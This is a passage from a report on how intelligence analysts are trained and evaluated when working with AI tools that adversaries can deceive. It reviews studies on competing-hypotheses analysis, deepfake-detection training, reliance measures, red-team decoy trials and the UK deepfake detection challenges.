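Experiments with analysis of competing hypotheses have found little benefit. Dhami and colleagues tested it on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, had half a day's training in the method and then used it. All the analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man.

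Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method chose the right tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have given 25%.

The method did change how people worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well each fact separated the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained. But only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained. Nine of the trained analysts also reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. Few of them followed the method fully, and only five based their choice solely on the evidence against each hypothesis.

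With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its instructions also ruled out deception by saying that the man had taken a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method which doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but both groups received a complete list of hypotheses. The method may be most useful when it makes somebody consider an explanation that everyone else has missed, as the analyst did at Rabta.

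Whitesmith (*Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, 2020) tested the version of the method that the Cabinet Office teaches to UK analysts, using a scenario adapted from intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived, but the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. The possibility of deception or dishonesty affected participants' judgements of credibility more than anything else did. However, the experiment measured bias and did not test whether the method helped participants detect deception. Whitesmith concludes that better working conditions would reduce bias more than the method does.

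An older experiment, with only 24 participants, was slightly more favourable. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) found that the method reduced bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with some.

Heuer defends the method as a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves a record of how an analyst reached a judgement. He has also argued that it helps teams see exactly where they disagree, though Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this. The record is still useful because an office that suspects a tool has been deceived can look up every matrix that relied on it.

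Karvetski and Mandel dispute another defence of structured methods, that they may be imperfect but are very unlikely to do harm. They cite experiments in which using a structured method made people's probability judgements less coherent. In one experiment, the participants' combined judgements were less accurate after they used the method.

Another objection to this research is that real evidence doesn't come with exact and reliable numbers. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check described in words such as "likely", and from two informants of varying reliability. The method again gave no advantage, although the experiment measured the consistency of people's judgements, not their accuracy. Participants also saw only one slide introducing the method.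 The informants could be wrong, but participants were told that the two had not communicated with each other, so there was no coordinated deception to consider.

The case against the method is somewhat weaker than it looks from the number of papers, because two of the critical papers study the same 50 analysts and Mandel is an author of several of the critical papers.

The method may be most useful for deception analysis because it shows the analyst what to look for next. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends repeating the analysis and using it to identify evidence that would clearly disprove a hypothesis. In the howitzer example, the matrix might prompt the analyst to request three weeks of radar images before anyone thought to look for lorries.

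## How are analysts trained to work with AI that can be deceived?

The most promising way to train analysts is to let them practise with a tool that sometimes fails, then show them what they missed. Just warning them that the tool can be wrong seems to do much less. Lessons in spotting fakes help a little, but in several studies they also made people reject more genuine material. Most of this evidence comes from students or online workers who took a test within hours of the training.

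### UK and US training

People in the UK can become intelligence analysts through an apprenticeship. Skills England (2018) sets out a level 4 course, roughly equivalent to the first year of a degree, that typically takes 18 to 24 months of learning on and off the job. Assessors then judge trainees on a work-based project, a test of knowledge and skills, and an interview. Another Skills England plan for the same apprenticeship also requires a project but allows more choice about the other methods. An assessor could build the project around an AI tool that an adversary had deceived, but neither list of methods requires this.

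The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy teaches assessment analysts from across government. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues recommended that the academy find out the training that analysts need for AI-enriched intelligence, which suggests that the question was still unsettled.

In defence, JSP 936 requires teams to train staff until they are competent. The ministry's public account of its progress mentions training in AI ethics, but doesn't specify what analysts learn or whether they practise with a deceived tool.

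In 2024 an expert spent 30 minutes teaching 32 US government intelligence analysts to tell AI-generated images from photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes the lesson and the analysts' performance before and after it. The study is much better evidence than a count of courses, but the lesson was part of an experiment and doesn't show what US agencies routinely teach.

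### Ellison's case for teaching everyone

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay that has not been peer reviewed, Ellison (2026) argues that every all-source analyst should learn enough about AI to question what it produces, but does not ask them to learn how to build or operate the tools. Analysts would learn to ask what kinds of question a tool can answer and whether the decision-maker needs any of them answered. They would also ask whether the tool's training data resembles the material in front of them, and what its output represents. For example, a number on the screen could be a measurement or an estimate that depends on several assumptions.

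Ellison doesn't want to leave these questions to specialists. Some have a commercial or professional interest in making the tools seem impressive, and specialists' technical training often neglects such questions. Younger analysts may need the teaching too, because people who grew up with digital technology may trust AI output more.

The essay distinguishes "AI-facilitated" outputs from "AI-generated" ones. For AI-facilitated outputs, software speeds up work that analysts could do themselves, so they can check a sample by hand and need little extra training. AI-generated outputs contain findings that analysts could not have reached alone, and Ellison thinks analysts need much more training to work with them.

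That division makes sense for ordinary errors, but it could mislead a service that is worried about deception. Labels on vehicles in photographs count as AI-facilitated because analysts could produce them themselves, yet decoys and camouflage are meant to make them wrong. Checking a sample by hand doesn't help if the decoy also fools the analyst.

A companion article, Ellison's *Understanding AI-enabled Outputs* (2026), expands the syllabus to cover the difference between predicting from a known mechanism and extending a pattern in the data. A tide table is based on a known mechanism, but a forecast of next week's lorry traffic at a barracks usually extends a pattern, which an adversary can break by moving the lorries at night.

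The evidence for the essay's proposal is thin. Ellison relies mainly on a 2019 report by the consultancy Deloitte, a 2022 report on human-AI teaming by the US National Academies, and a 2024 survey of how intelligence agencies use AI. The essay reports no trial of the training. Ellison lists deception, alongside chance and faulty methods, as a reason an output might match an analyst's expectations and still be wrong. Ellison's warning that analysts examine such outputs less carefully is a good point and fits Magruder's principle. But asking whether the training data resembles a new picture would not expose a good decoy.

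Analysts have to learn how a tool fails. They also need separate practice to recognise an adversary's deception and to stay able to work without the tool.

### Practising with a tool that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing a tool's failures teaches more than hearing about them. They asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand.

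On a second day, the students practised with the aid. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to check it. The aid worked perfectly for half the students but missed two of the ten faults for the others. The experimenter told this second group which faults they had detected.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. The second group had also been checking the system more often when no alarm was showing, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

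The experienced group's advantage had disappeared by the second missed fault, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group overlooked. Being caught out once seems to have taught the warned students what the others had learnt during practice. Analysts rarely get such feedback at work, but training can provide it.

Experience of missed alarms did not protect the students against a wrong diagnosis. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had not checked enough, but about a fifth had looked up everything they needed to reject it. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

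An imagery analyst should therefore practise with both camouflaged launchers that the tool doesn't mark and decoys that it labels as real guns. Practising with only one of these may leave the analyst unprepared for the other. This advice is inferred from an experiment with about a dozen students in each group, in which the researchers programmed the aid to fail. The students took the test on the same day as the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

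### Learning what deception looks like

Software can sometimes find signs of deception that people overlook, so it might be able to teach people to spot them. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, using the hotel reviews that Lai and Tan had used earlier. They ran three experiments, each with 480 online workers who judged 20 reviews.

In the first experiment, some workers read guidelines, one of which said that genuine reviews describe rooms and locations in more concrete detail. Others guessed whether each of ten example reviews was fake, then saw the answer and the words that had most influenced a classifier. Some did both, and a control group had no training.

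Workers tested straight after a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, while the classifier was right 86% of the time. All five types of tutorial produced better scores than no training, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The type of training explained about 3% of the variation in workers' scores (η² = 0.033).

In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and some workers also saw coloured highlights on the reviews they were judging. The colours showed which words the classifier associated with fake or genuine reviews. Accuracy rose to about 70%. In the third experiment, tutorials still helped people who had highlights (η² = 0.049), so the teaching had some value beyond the live assistance.

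Participants rated the tutorials more highly than participants' scores justified. In the first experiment, 90% of those who received both guidelines and examples called the training useful, although their advantage over the control group was not statistically significant. An intelligence service that judged a course by trainee feedback could easily overestimate its value.

What the trainees learnt is a bigger problem for deception analysis. People who invent a hotel stay often name the city, so the classifier treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. In a smaller study, some trainees memorised such words. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison and mean something different. A deceiver who knew the rule could also leave the word out. The classifier happened to be right about all ten examples, so the trainees learnt its rules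 without seeing them fail.

The US analysts' lesson was broader. The expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointing out strange hands, waxy skin, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and details that did not fit the culture or period, and warned them not to rely on any single clue. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones afterwards, half of them AI-generated. One group saw image set A first, and the other saw set B first.

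Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real photographs. These figures are probably too high because they come from subtracting one group's improvement from the other's, which in this design largely measures how much easier one set of images was. Averaging the two groups' improvements cancels out that difference. Using the paper's estimates, this method gives an overall gain of about 5.5 points, from roughly 70% to 75%, with gains of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones.

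That is still a useful result for half an hour's teaching, and the participants were working analysts. But they took the second test immediately, and the images came from 2024 software. Later software may not make the same mistakes. The lesson also covered only fabricated pictures, not genuine pictures of staged scenes.

### Does training only make people more suspicious?

Someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake, so a training course can seem to work when it has only made people more suspicious. Researchers separate skill from suspicion with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which compares how often people call fakes fake with how often they call genuine items fake. It is zero for someone who cannot tell the two apart, however suspicious that person is.

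The US lesson did improve the analysts' skill, raising d′ by 0.36 (p = 0.003). They became only slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

Other courses have had a clearer drawback. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which training improved people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real faces by 5. Overall accuracy would clearly improve in a test with equal numbers of each, but would fall by almost 4 points if only 5% of the faces were fake. Training would raise overall accuracy only if more than a fifth of the faces were fake. An intelligence service might still accept a drop in overall accuracy if missing a fake did far more harm than doubting a real picture.

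Even the better result leaves many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 images were fake, then at the average rates from the US experiment, analysts would flag about 39 fakes and 342 real photographs before the lesson, so roughly one flag in ten would be correct. After the lesson, they would flag about 43 fakes and 314 real photographs, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct.

Analysts can distrust a tool as indiscriminately as they trust it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to how a language model's advice was displayed, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertainty. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and in some cases people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. The study tested displays rather than training, but a course that only repeated the disclaimer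 could well have the same effect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often count how many people switch to the AI's answer. A fall in that count could mean people are rejecting more good advice.

The same lesson can affect people differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that a tutorial improved appropriate reliance among people who had overrated their own performance, worsened it among those who had underrated themselves, and made little difference to the rest. Trainers could therefore test how accurately people judge their own performance, then teach overraters and underraters differently. A short introduction to AI might increase reliance, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI followed AI advice more than those with the least.

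The objection is therefore a good reason to include plenty of genuine material in the exercises, but not to abandon training. Written advice alone is a poor substitute for training. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which text-only checklists for spotting fake faces produced no significant improvement. They also cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips on false news improved Americans' judgement at first but had no lasting effect.

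### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

Two of the incidents in Dorton's interviews suggest that analysts who always use a tool may lose the skill they need to check it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes officers moving from collecting and processing data by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs. But processing data by hand is also how many of them learn to recognize a wrong output.

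The students on the simulated spacecraft could notice a missed fault partly because they had spent four hours learning to find faults themselves. A new analyst who has only seen labelled images would not have that skill. It makes sense to teach the manual work first, and then to have experienced analysts regularly do some of it without the tool.

Trainers also need to test this skill without the tool. Workers in Lai and colleagues' experiments did about 10 points better with the highlights, so testing them with the tool would have overstated what they could do alone. Ellison gives another reason to preserve traditional skills. Some intelligence questions concern events with no close precedent, so there may be too little relevant data for AI to help much.

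### One possible session

The following half-day course for imagery analysts is an untested example. The trainers would need 60 sites whose contents they already know.

| Exercise | What the analysts do | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sites, no tool | Identify the vehicles and record how sure they are | Working without the tool |
| 30 sites, with the tool | Record a judgement, then see the tool's labels; it misses two launchers under netting and labels two decoys as real guns | Knowing how the tool fails |
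| 10 sites, with reports from other sources | Decide what an adversary would want them to believe, and request one more piece of evidence | Recognising deception |

The trainers would reveal the answers after each exercise. In the last exercise, three sites would contain decoys and seven would be genuine, including two batteries with suspicious features, such as a lack of tracks on hard ground. The trainers would count both the decoys caught and the false alarms, so an analyst who called all ten sites deceptive would be scored as catching every decoy and raising seven false alarms.

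The tool would be wrong at four of the 30 sites in the second exercise, which is probably a far higher error rate than in the analysts' regular work. The trainers should tell the analysts this, because otherwise the analysts may reject correct labels when they return to work. A shorter test on new sites a month later would show how much they had retained.

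## How can a team of analysts and AI be evaluated?

The best way to evaluate a team is to give it material that the testers know to be true or false, include some deception that a red team designed to fool the AI tool, and count each kind of mistake separately. No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with serving intelligence analysts. The UK has held large deepfake detection exercises, but the government's accounts of them don't include scores. Dstl doubts that laboratory trials suit intelligence work, and several of the difficulties it raises are real.

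### The tool's score is not the team's

Testing the tool alone measures how often its labels are right, but not what analysts do with them. For example, Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to 51% when people could overrule it.

A tool's score also depends on the items in the test. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an estimated accuracy of 65% on held-back data for the detector in Groh and colleagues' deepfake experiment, but Berger and colleagues give 78% for the 54 videos that participants judged. People who saw the detector's estimates were right 73% of the time, so the higher figure supports the suspicion that the tool alone did better than they did. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring people, tool and team on the same items.

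### What to count

Two rates describe how well anyone, or anything, detects deception:

- Sensitivity = deceptions caught ÷ (deceptions caught + deceptions missed)
- False alarm rate = genuine items flagged ÷ all genuine items

A team's evaluation needs both sensitivity and the false alarm rate, because an analyst can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every report. When deception is rare, most flags can be wrong even at a low false alarm rate, as the example of 1,000 reports showed.

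To measure how analysts use the tool, testers ask for a judgement, show the tool's output and then ask for a final judgement. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two formulas that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
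- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

An analyst with perfectly appropriate reliance would score 100% on both. Bo and colleagues also combine the two into a ratio, dividing how often people accept correct advice by how often they accept wrong advice. The ratio loses information because someone who accepts 80% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice gets the same score, 4, as someone who accepts 40% and 10%.

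*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched answers. None of these measures shows whether people followed the AI when it was right or when it was wrong. Trust questionnaires don't either, since people may report high trust in a tool simply because it agrees with them.

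*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it matters to measure reliance separately for cases where the AI is wrong. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 points with one display and 3.8 with another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These results give no sign that explanations help analysts notice when an AI tool has been deceived, though an office that saw only the overall gain might conclude that they do.

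Neither of Schemmer's formulas counts cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. This is a serious gap for deception analysis, because an analyst could score 100% on both measures and still miss every decoy that also fools the AI. An older approach described by Raees and Papangelis counts these cases as over-reliance, but it can't show whether the AI caused the analyst's mistake. Testers should separately report the decoys that both the analyst and the AI miss.

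Testers should also ask analysts how sure they are of each judgement. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of 50 judgements, about 40 should be right. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), which tested people without AI help, found that their confidence often didn't match their accuracy, even after they got feedback on the same deepfakes. Testers can also check whether analysts are too suspicious overall by comparing the share of items they call deceptive with the true share. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used a similar measure with medical cases, counting how often lay participants chose each of three diseases before and after AI advice.

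Time is measured from an item's arrival to a final judgement, including the time analysts spend on false alarms. According to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, police can find up to a million child abuse images on a single seized phone. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a million real images as AI-generated, officers would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Meeting a speed target also doesn't show that a system is accurate. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the UK's Electoral Commission is developing an AI system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. A system could meet that target while missing most of the fakes.

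### A trial with three kinds of material

Suppose a service wants to test a tool that spots decoy guns. The testers collect 1,000 images: 800 of real guns, 180 of ordinary decoys, and 20 of decoys built by a red team that has studied the tool. Analysts classify some images alone and others with the tool, and the tool also classifies every image without an analyst.

No analyst should see the same image twice, because they may remember it. The testers should also rotate the sets of images between conditions, so that an easy set doesn't favour one condition. The red team has to commit to its 20 decoys before the scored test. If it kept only the decoys that had already fooled the tool, the tool would score zero whatever its quality.

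These results are invented:

| Material | Correct: analysts alone | Correct: tool alone | Correct: analysts with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 real guns | 680 | 720 | 736 |
| 180 ordinary decoys | 108 | 153 | 153 |
| 20 decoys built to fool the tool | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| All 1,000 images | 800 (80.0%) | 875 (87.5%) | 894 (89.4%) |

On average the team beats both the analysts and the tool. It also has the highest sensitivity across all 200 decoys, at 79% compared with 60% for the analysts and 77.5% for the tool. But analysts catch only 5 of the 20 decoys that the red team built when they use the tool, compared with 12 when they work without it. If the team had missed all 20, its average would still have been 88.9%.

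The analysts' first answers help explain the failure. Suppose the analysts at first caught 15 ordinary decoys that the tool missed, and stuck to their answer on 12 of them, a relative self-reliance of 80%. The tool missed 18 of the red team's decoys. The analysts had caught 10 of those at first but stuck to their answer on only 3, or 30%, perhaps because the tool gave such high confidence scores to the guns being real. Pooling all the decoys would give 15 out of 25, or 60%, and hide the difference.

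The other 8 decoys fooled both the analysts and the tool. Teaching the analysts to keep their own judgments when the tool disagrees could raise the number of decoys the team catches from 5 to at most 12. To catch the other 8, the team would need another source, such as radar.

A weakness of this design is that, at work, labels often appear on the screen from the start. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the two-step method and only four showed the advice from the start, with some using both. A service could give one group of analysts images that are already labelled and compare their misses with those of the other analysts, though it couldn't calculate how much the group relied on the labels.

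### How much can 20 decoys prove?

Suppose a team catches 14 of 20 planted decoys, or 70%. The 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the team might catch only about half of decoys or the large majority of them.

Those limits come from Wilson's formula. With n decoys and an observed catch rate p, the limits are [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the team caught 140 of 200 decoys, again 70%, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. If it caught all 20 of 20, the interval would still be 84% to 100%.

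The alarming result in the table is therefore less certain than it looks. If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as 5 against 12 out of 20 would still occur about 5% of the time. The gap is large enough for a service to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool had an effect.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 results are independent. Showing one decoy to 20 analysts produces 20 answers, but very little evidence of how the analysts would handle a different decoy. Making more test material costs little if the red team is altering image files, but much more if it is building rubber guns and driving them to a field.

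### Dstl's case against the laboratory

In its 2023 guide, Dstl describes measuring the effect of AI on intelligence analysis as a significant challenge. Few people in the military are free to take part in controlled tests, and getting permission takes a long time. Even then, researchers may collect too little data for statistically significant results.

The right answer is often unknown. Analysts and commanders rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen a different course of action. Dstl adds that laboratories can't always reproduce the complexity of real operations, in which goals shift and each decision affects the next. It thinks experiments on analysts' biases are often too unrealistic to be very useful for intelligence work.

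The shortage of people is a real obstacle, as the 20 decoys show, but Dstl's alternatives have the same problem, since interviewing five analysts also gives a small sample. The lack of a known answer is a strong objection to grading forecasts of a government's intentions, but a much weaker one when testers plant the deception themselves and know which guns are fake. The artificial setting of a test matters more for some questions than others. A laboratory can show whether analysts abandon a correct judgement when a label contradicts it, but probably not whether they would do so when they are tired and a commander is waiting.

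### What the alternatives can't show

Dstl prefers to test tools with real users on real problems, an approach it calls "field to learn". Such trials can expose practical problems, but they can't produce a miss rate, because nobody knows how many decoys got past both the analysts and the tool. Analysts may also check more carefully because someone is watching.

Interviews can uncover the reasoning behind a decision. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) recommends 90-minute interviews with at least three to five experts in each role, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results. The guide is for designing systems, but its questions about calibrated trust and noticing anomalies would also suit an evaluation.

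In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Dstl describe six dimensions of human control over military AI that an interviewer could also use. They include whether the person has time to step in, understands the situation and the system, and can predict what the system will do. For a decoy detector, the interviewer might ask what the analyst expects it to do with a gun under netting. Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal" control, in which a person is formally involved but lacks the time, understanding or power to change anything.

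Interviews, like Dorton's incidents, can't produce an error rate. Dstl accepts that users may misjudge their own performance and still considers their experience relevant. That experience is relevant to whether the tool is usable, but an analyst's belief that they would notice if the tool had been deceived is very weak evidence that they would.

The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding people find their work. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose which contributed more to the workload. Each item's weight is the number of times it was chosen across the 15 pairs, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Dstl suggests using the questionnaire before and after the AI is introduced, and again at intervals,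 to see how people learn to use it.

The index doesn't measure whether analysts are right. Those in the invented trial might report a much lighter workload while missing 15 of the red team's 20 decoys. A drop in the score is more useful if testers also record how long analysts spend on images the tool hasn't marked. Dstl lists other measures, such as heart rate, changes in the skin and the key words people use as they work. These could reveal stress or attention, but an analyst may be calm because a decoy has fooled them.

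### Red teams outside the laboratory

A red-team exercise can meet some of Dstl's objections because analysts work in fairly natural conditions and the controllers know what is real, as they did at Zhurihe. One group builds the deception, and another does its ordinary analysis. To gather evidence about human-AI teaming, an intelligence service would also have to record how the software labelled the material, what the analysts thought before they saw the labels, and what they decided.

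The testers have to decide how much the red team may know about the tool. A red team that has never used it will produce ordinary decoys. One that can submit 50 images and see the scores can find out which features matter, and one with a copy of the model can test its decoys as often as it likes. The results mean little unless the testers report which of these they allowed. The exercise should also run for several rounds, so that each side can respond to the other. A team that catches 18 of 20 decoys in the first round may catch far fewer once the red team learns how they were caught.

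A service that can't spare analysts for an exercise could plant test images in their normal work. Two a week would provide 104 in a year. The analysts should agree to this in advance without knowing when the images will appear, and controllers would have to remove each image before it reached a real report. The results would only measure performance against the service's own red team, and a foreign adversary may have better materials, more patience or ideas the red team hasn't had.

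### The UK deepfake trials

The UK's Deepfake Detection Challenge is the closest public equivalent. In the 2024 round, developers had eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic items to work with. The government received 17 submissions and chose six teams to demonstrate their ideas, and tools from four of those teams went on to benchmark testing and user trials. The organisers concluded that data closer to real operations would have helped.

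Related work for Dstl concerned EVITA, a tool for detecting AI-generated video, text and audio. The organisers put quality ahead of volume and built a reusable "gold standard" test set and a repeatable evaluation method. A service could then rerun the same test after an update, although an adversary who obtained the test set could practise on it. The government's account gives no accuracy figures for EVITA or for the 2024 tools.

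The second round, in January 2026, combined benchmark testing with a live event, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* reports that over 350 people attended across four days, including some from INTERPOL and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Participants had to identify real, fake and partly manipulated media under pressure, in scenarios that included election security and fraudulent documents. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* quotes an organiser's higher figure of over 450 people, in 16 teams. The organisers released new datasets at different points in five scenarios to test how well the teams adapted.

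This was much more realistic than a survey of online workers, and some of the participants do similar work for a living. But neither account reports how many fakes the teams caught, how many genuine items they rejected, or whether they did better than their software alone. Releasing new material partway through tests adaptability, but facing an opponent who changes the fakes after seeing what the teams detect is a different test, and the organisers don't describe including one.

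The Home Office and its partners are also building a framework for evaluating deepfake detection. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* says the framework will measure how well detection tools perform on problems such as impersonation and fraud. That should make it easier to compare suppliers, which is difficult at present. Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector* quotes a government-commissioned report on the "variability in accuracy metrics and testing datasets". CEPIC's *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026), summarising a government report on the same market, says accuracy often falls significantly outside controlled tests. But a common standard for tools would not measure how well the people using them perform.

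Academic experiments from the same period have published results, but each lacks part of the trial described above. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) tested people and detectors side by side, not as a team, and found that people with more AI experience made fewer errors. Loconte and colleagues and the West Point study tested people with AI advice, but both groups of researchers generated the advice themselves, so nobody was trying to fool an AI.
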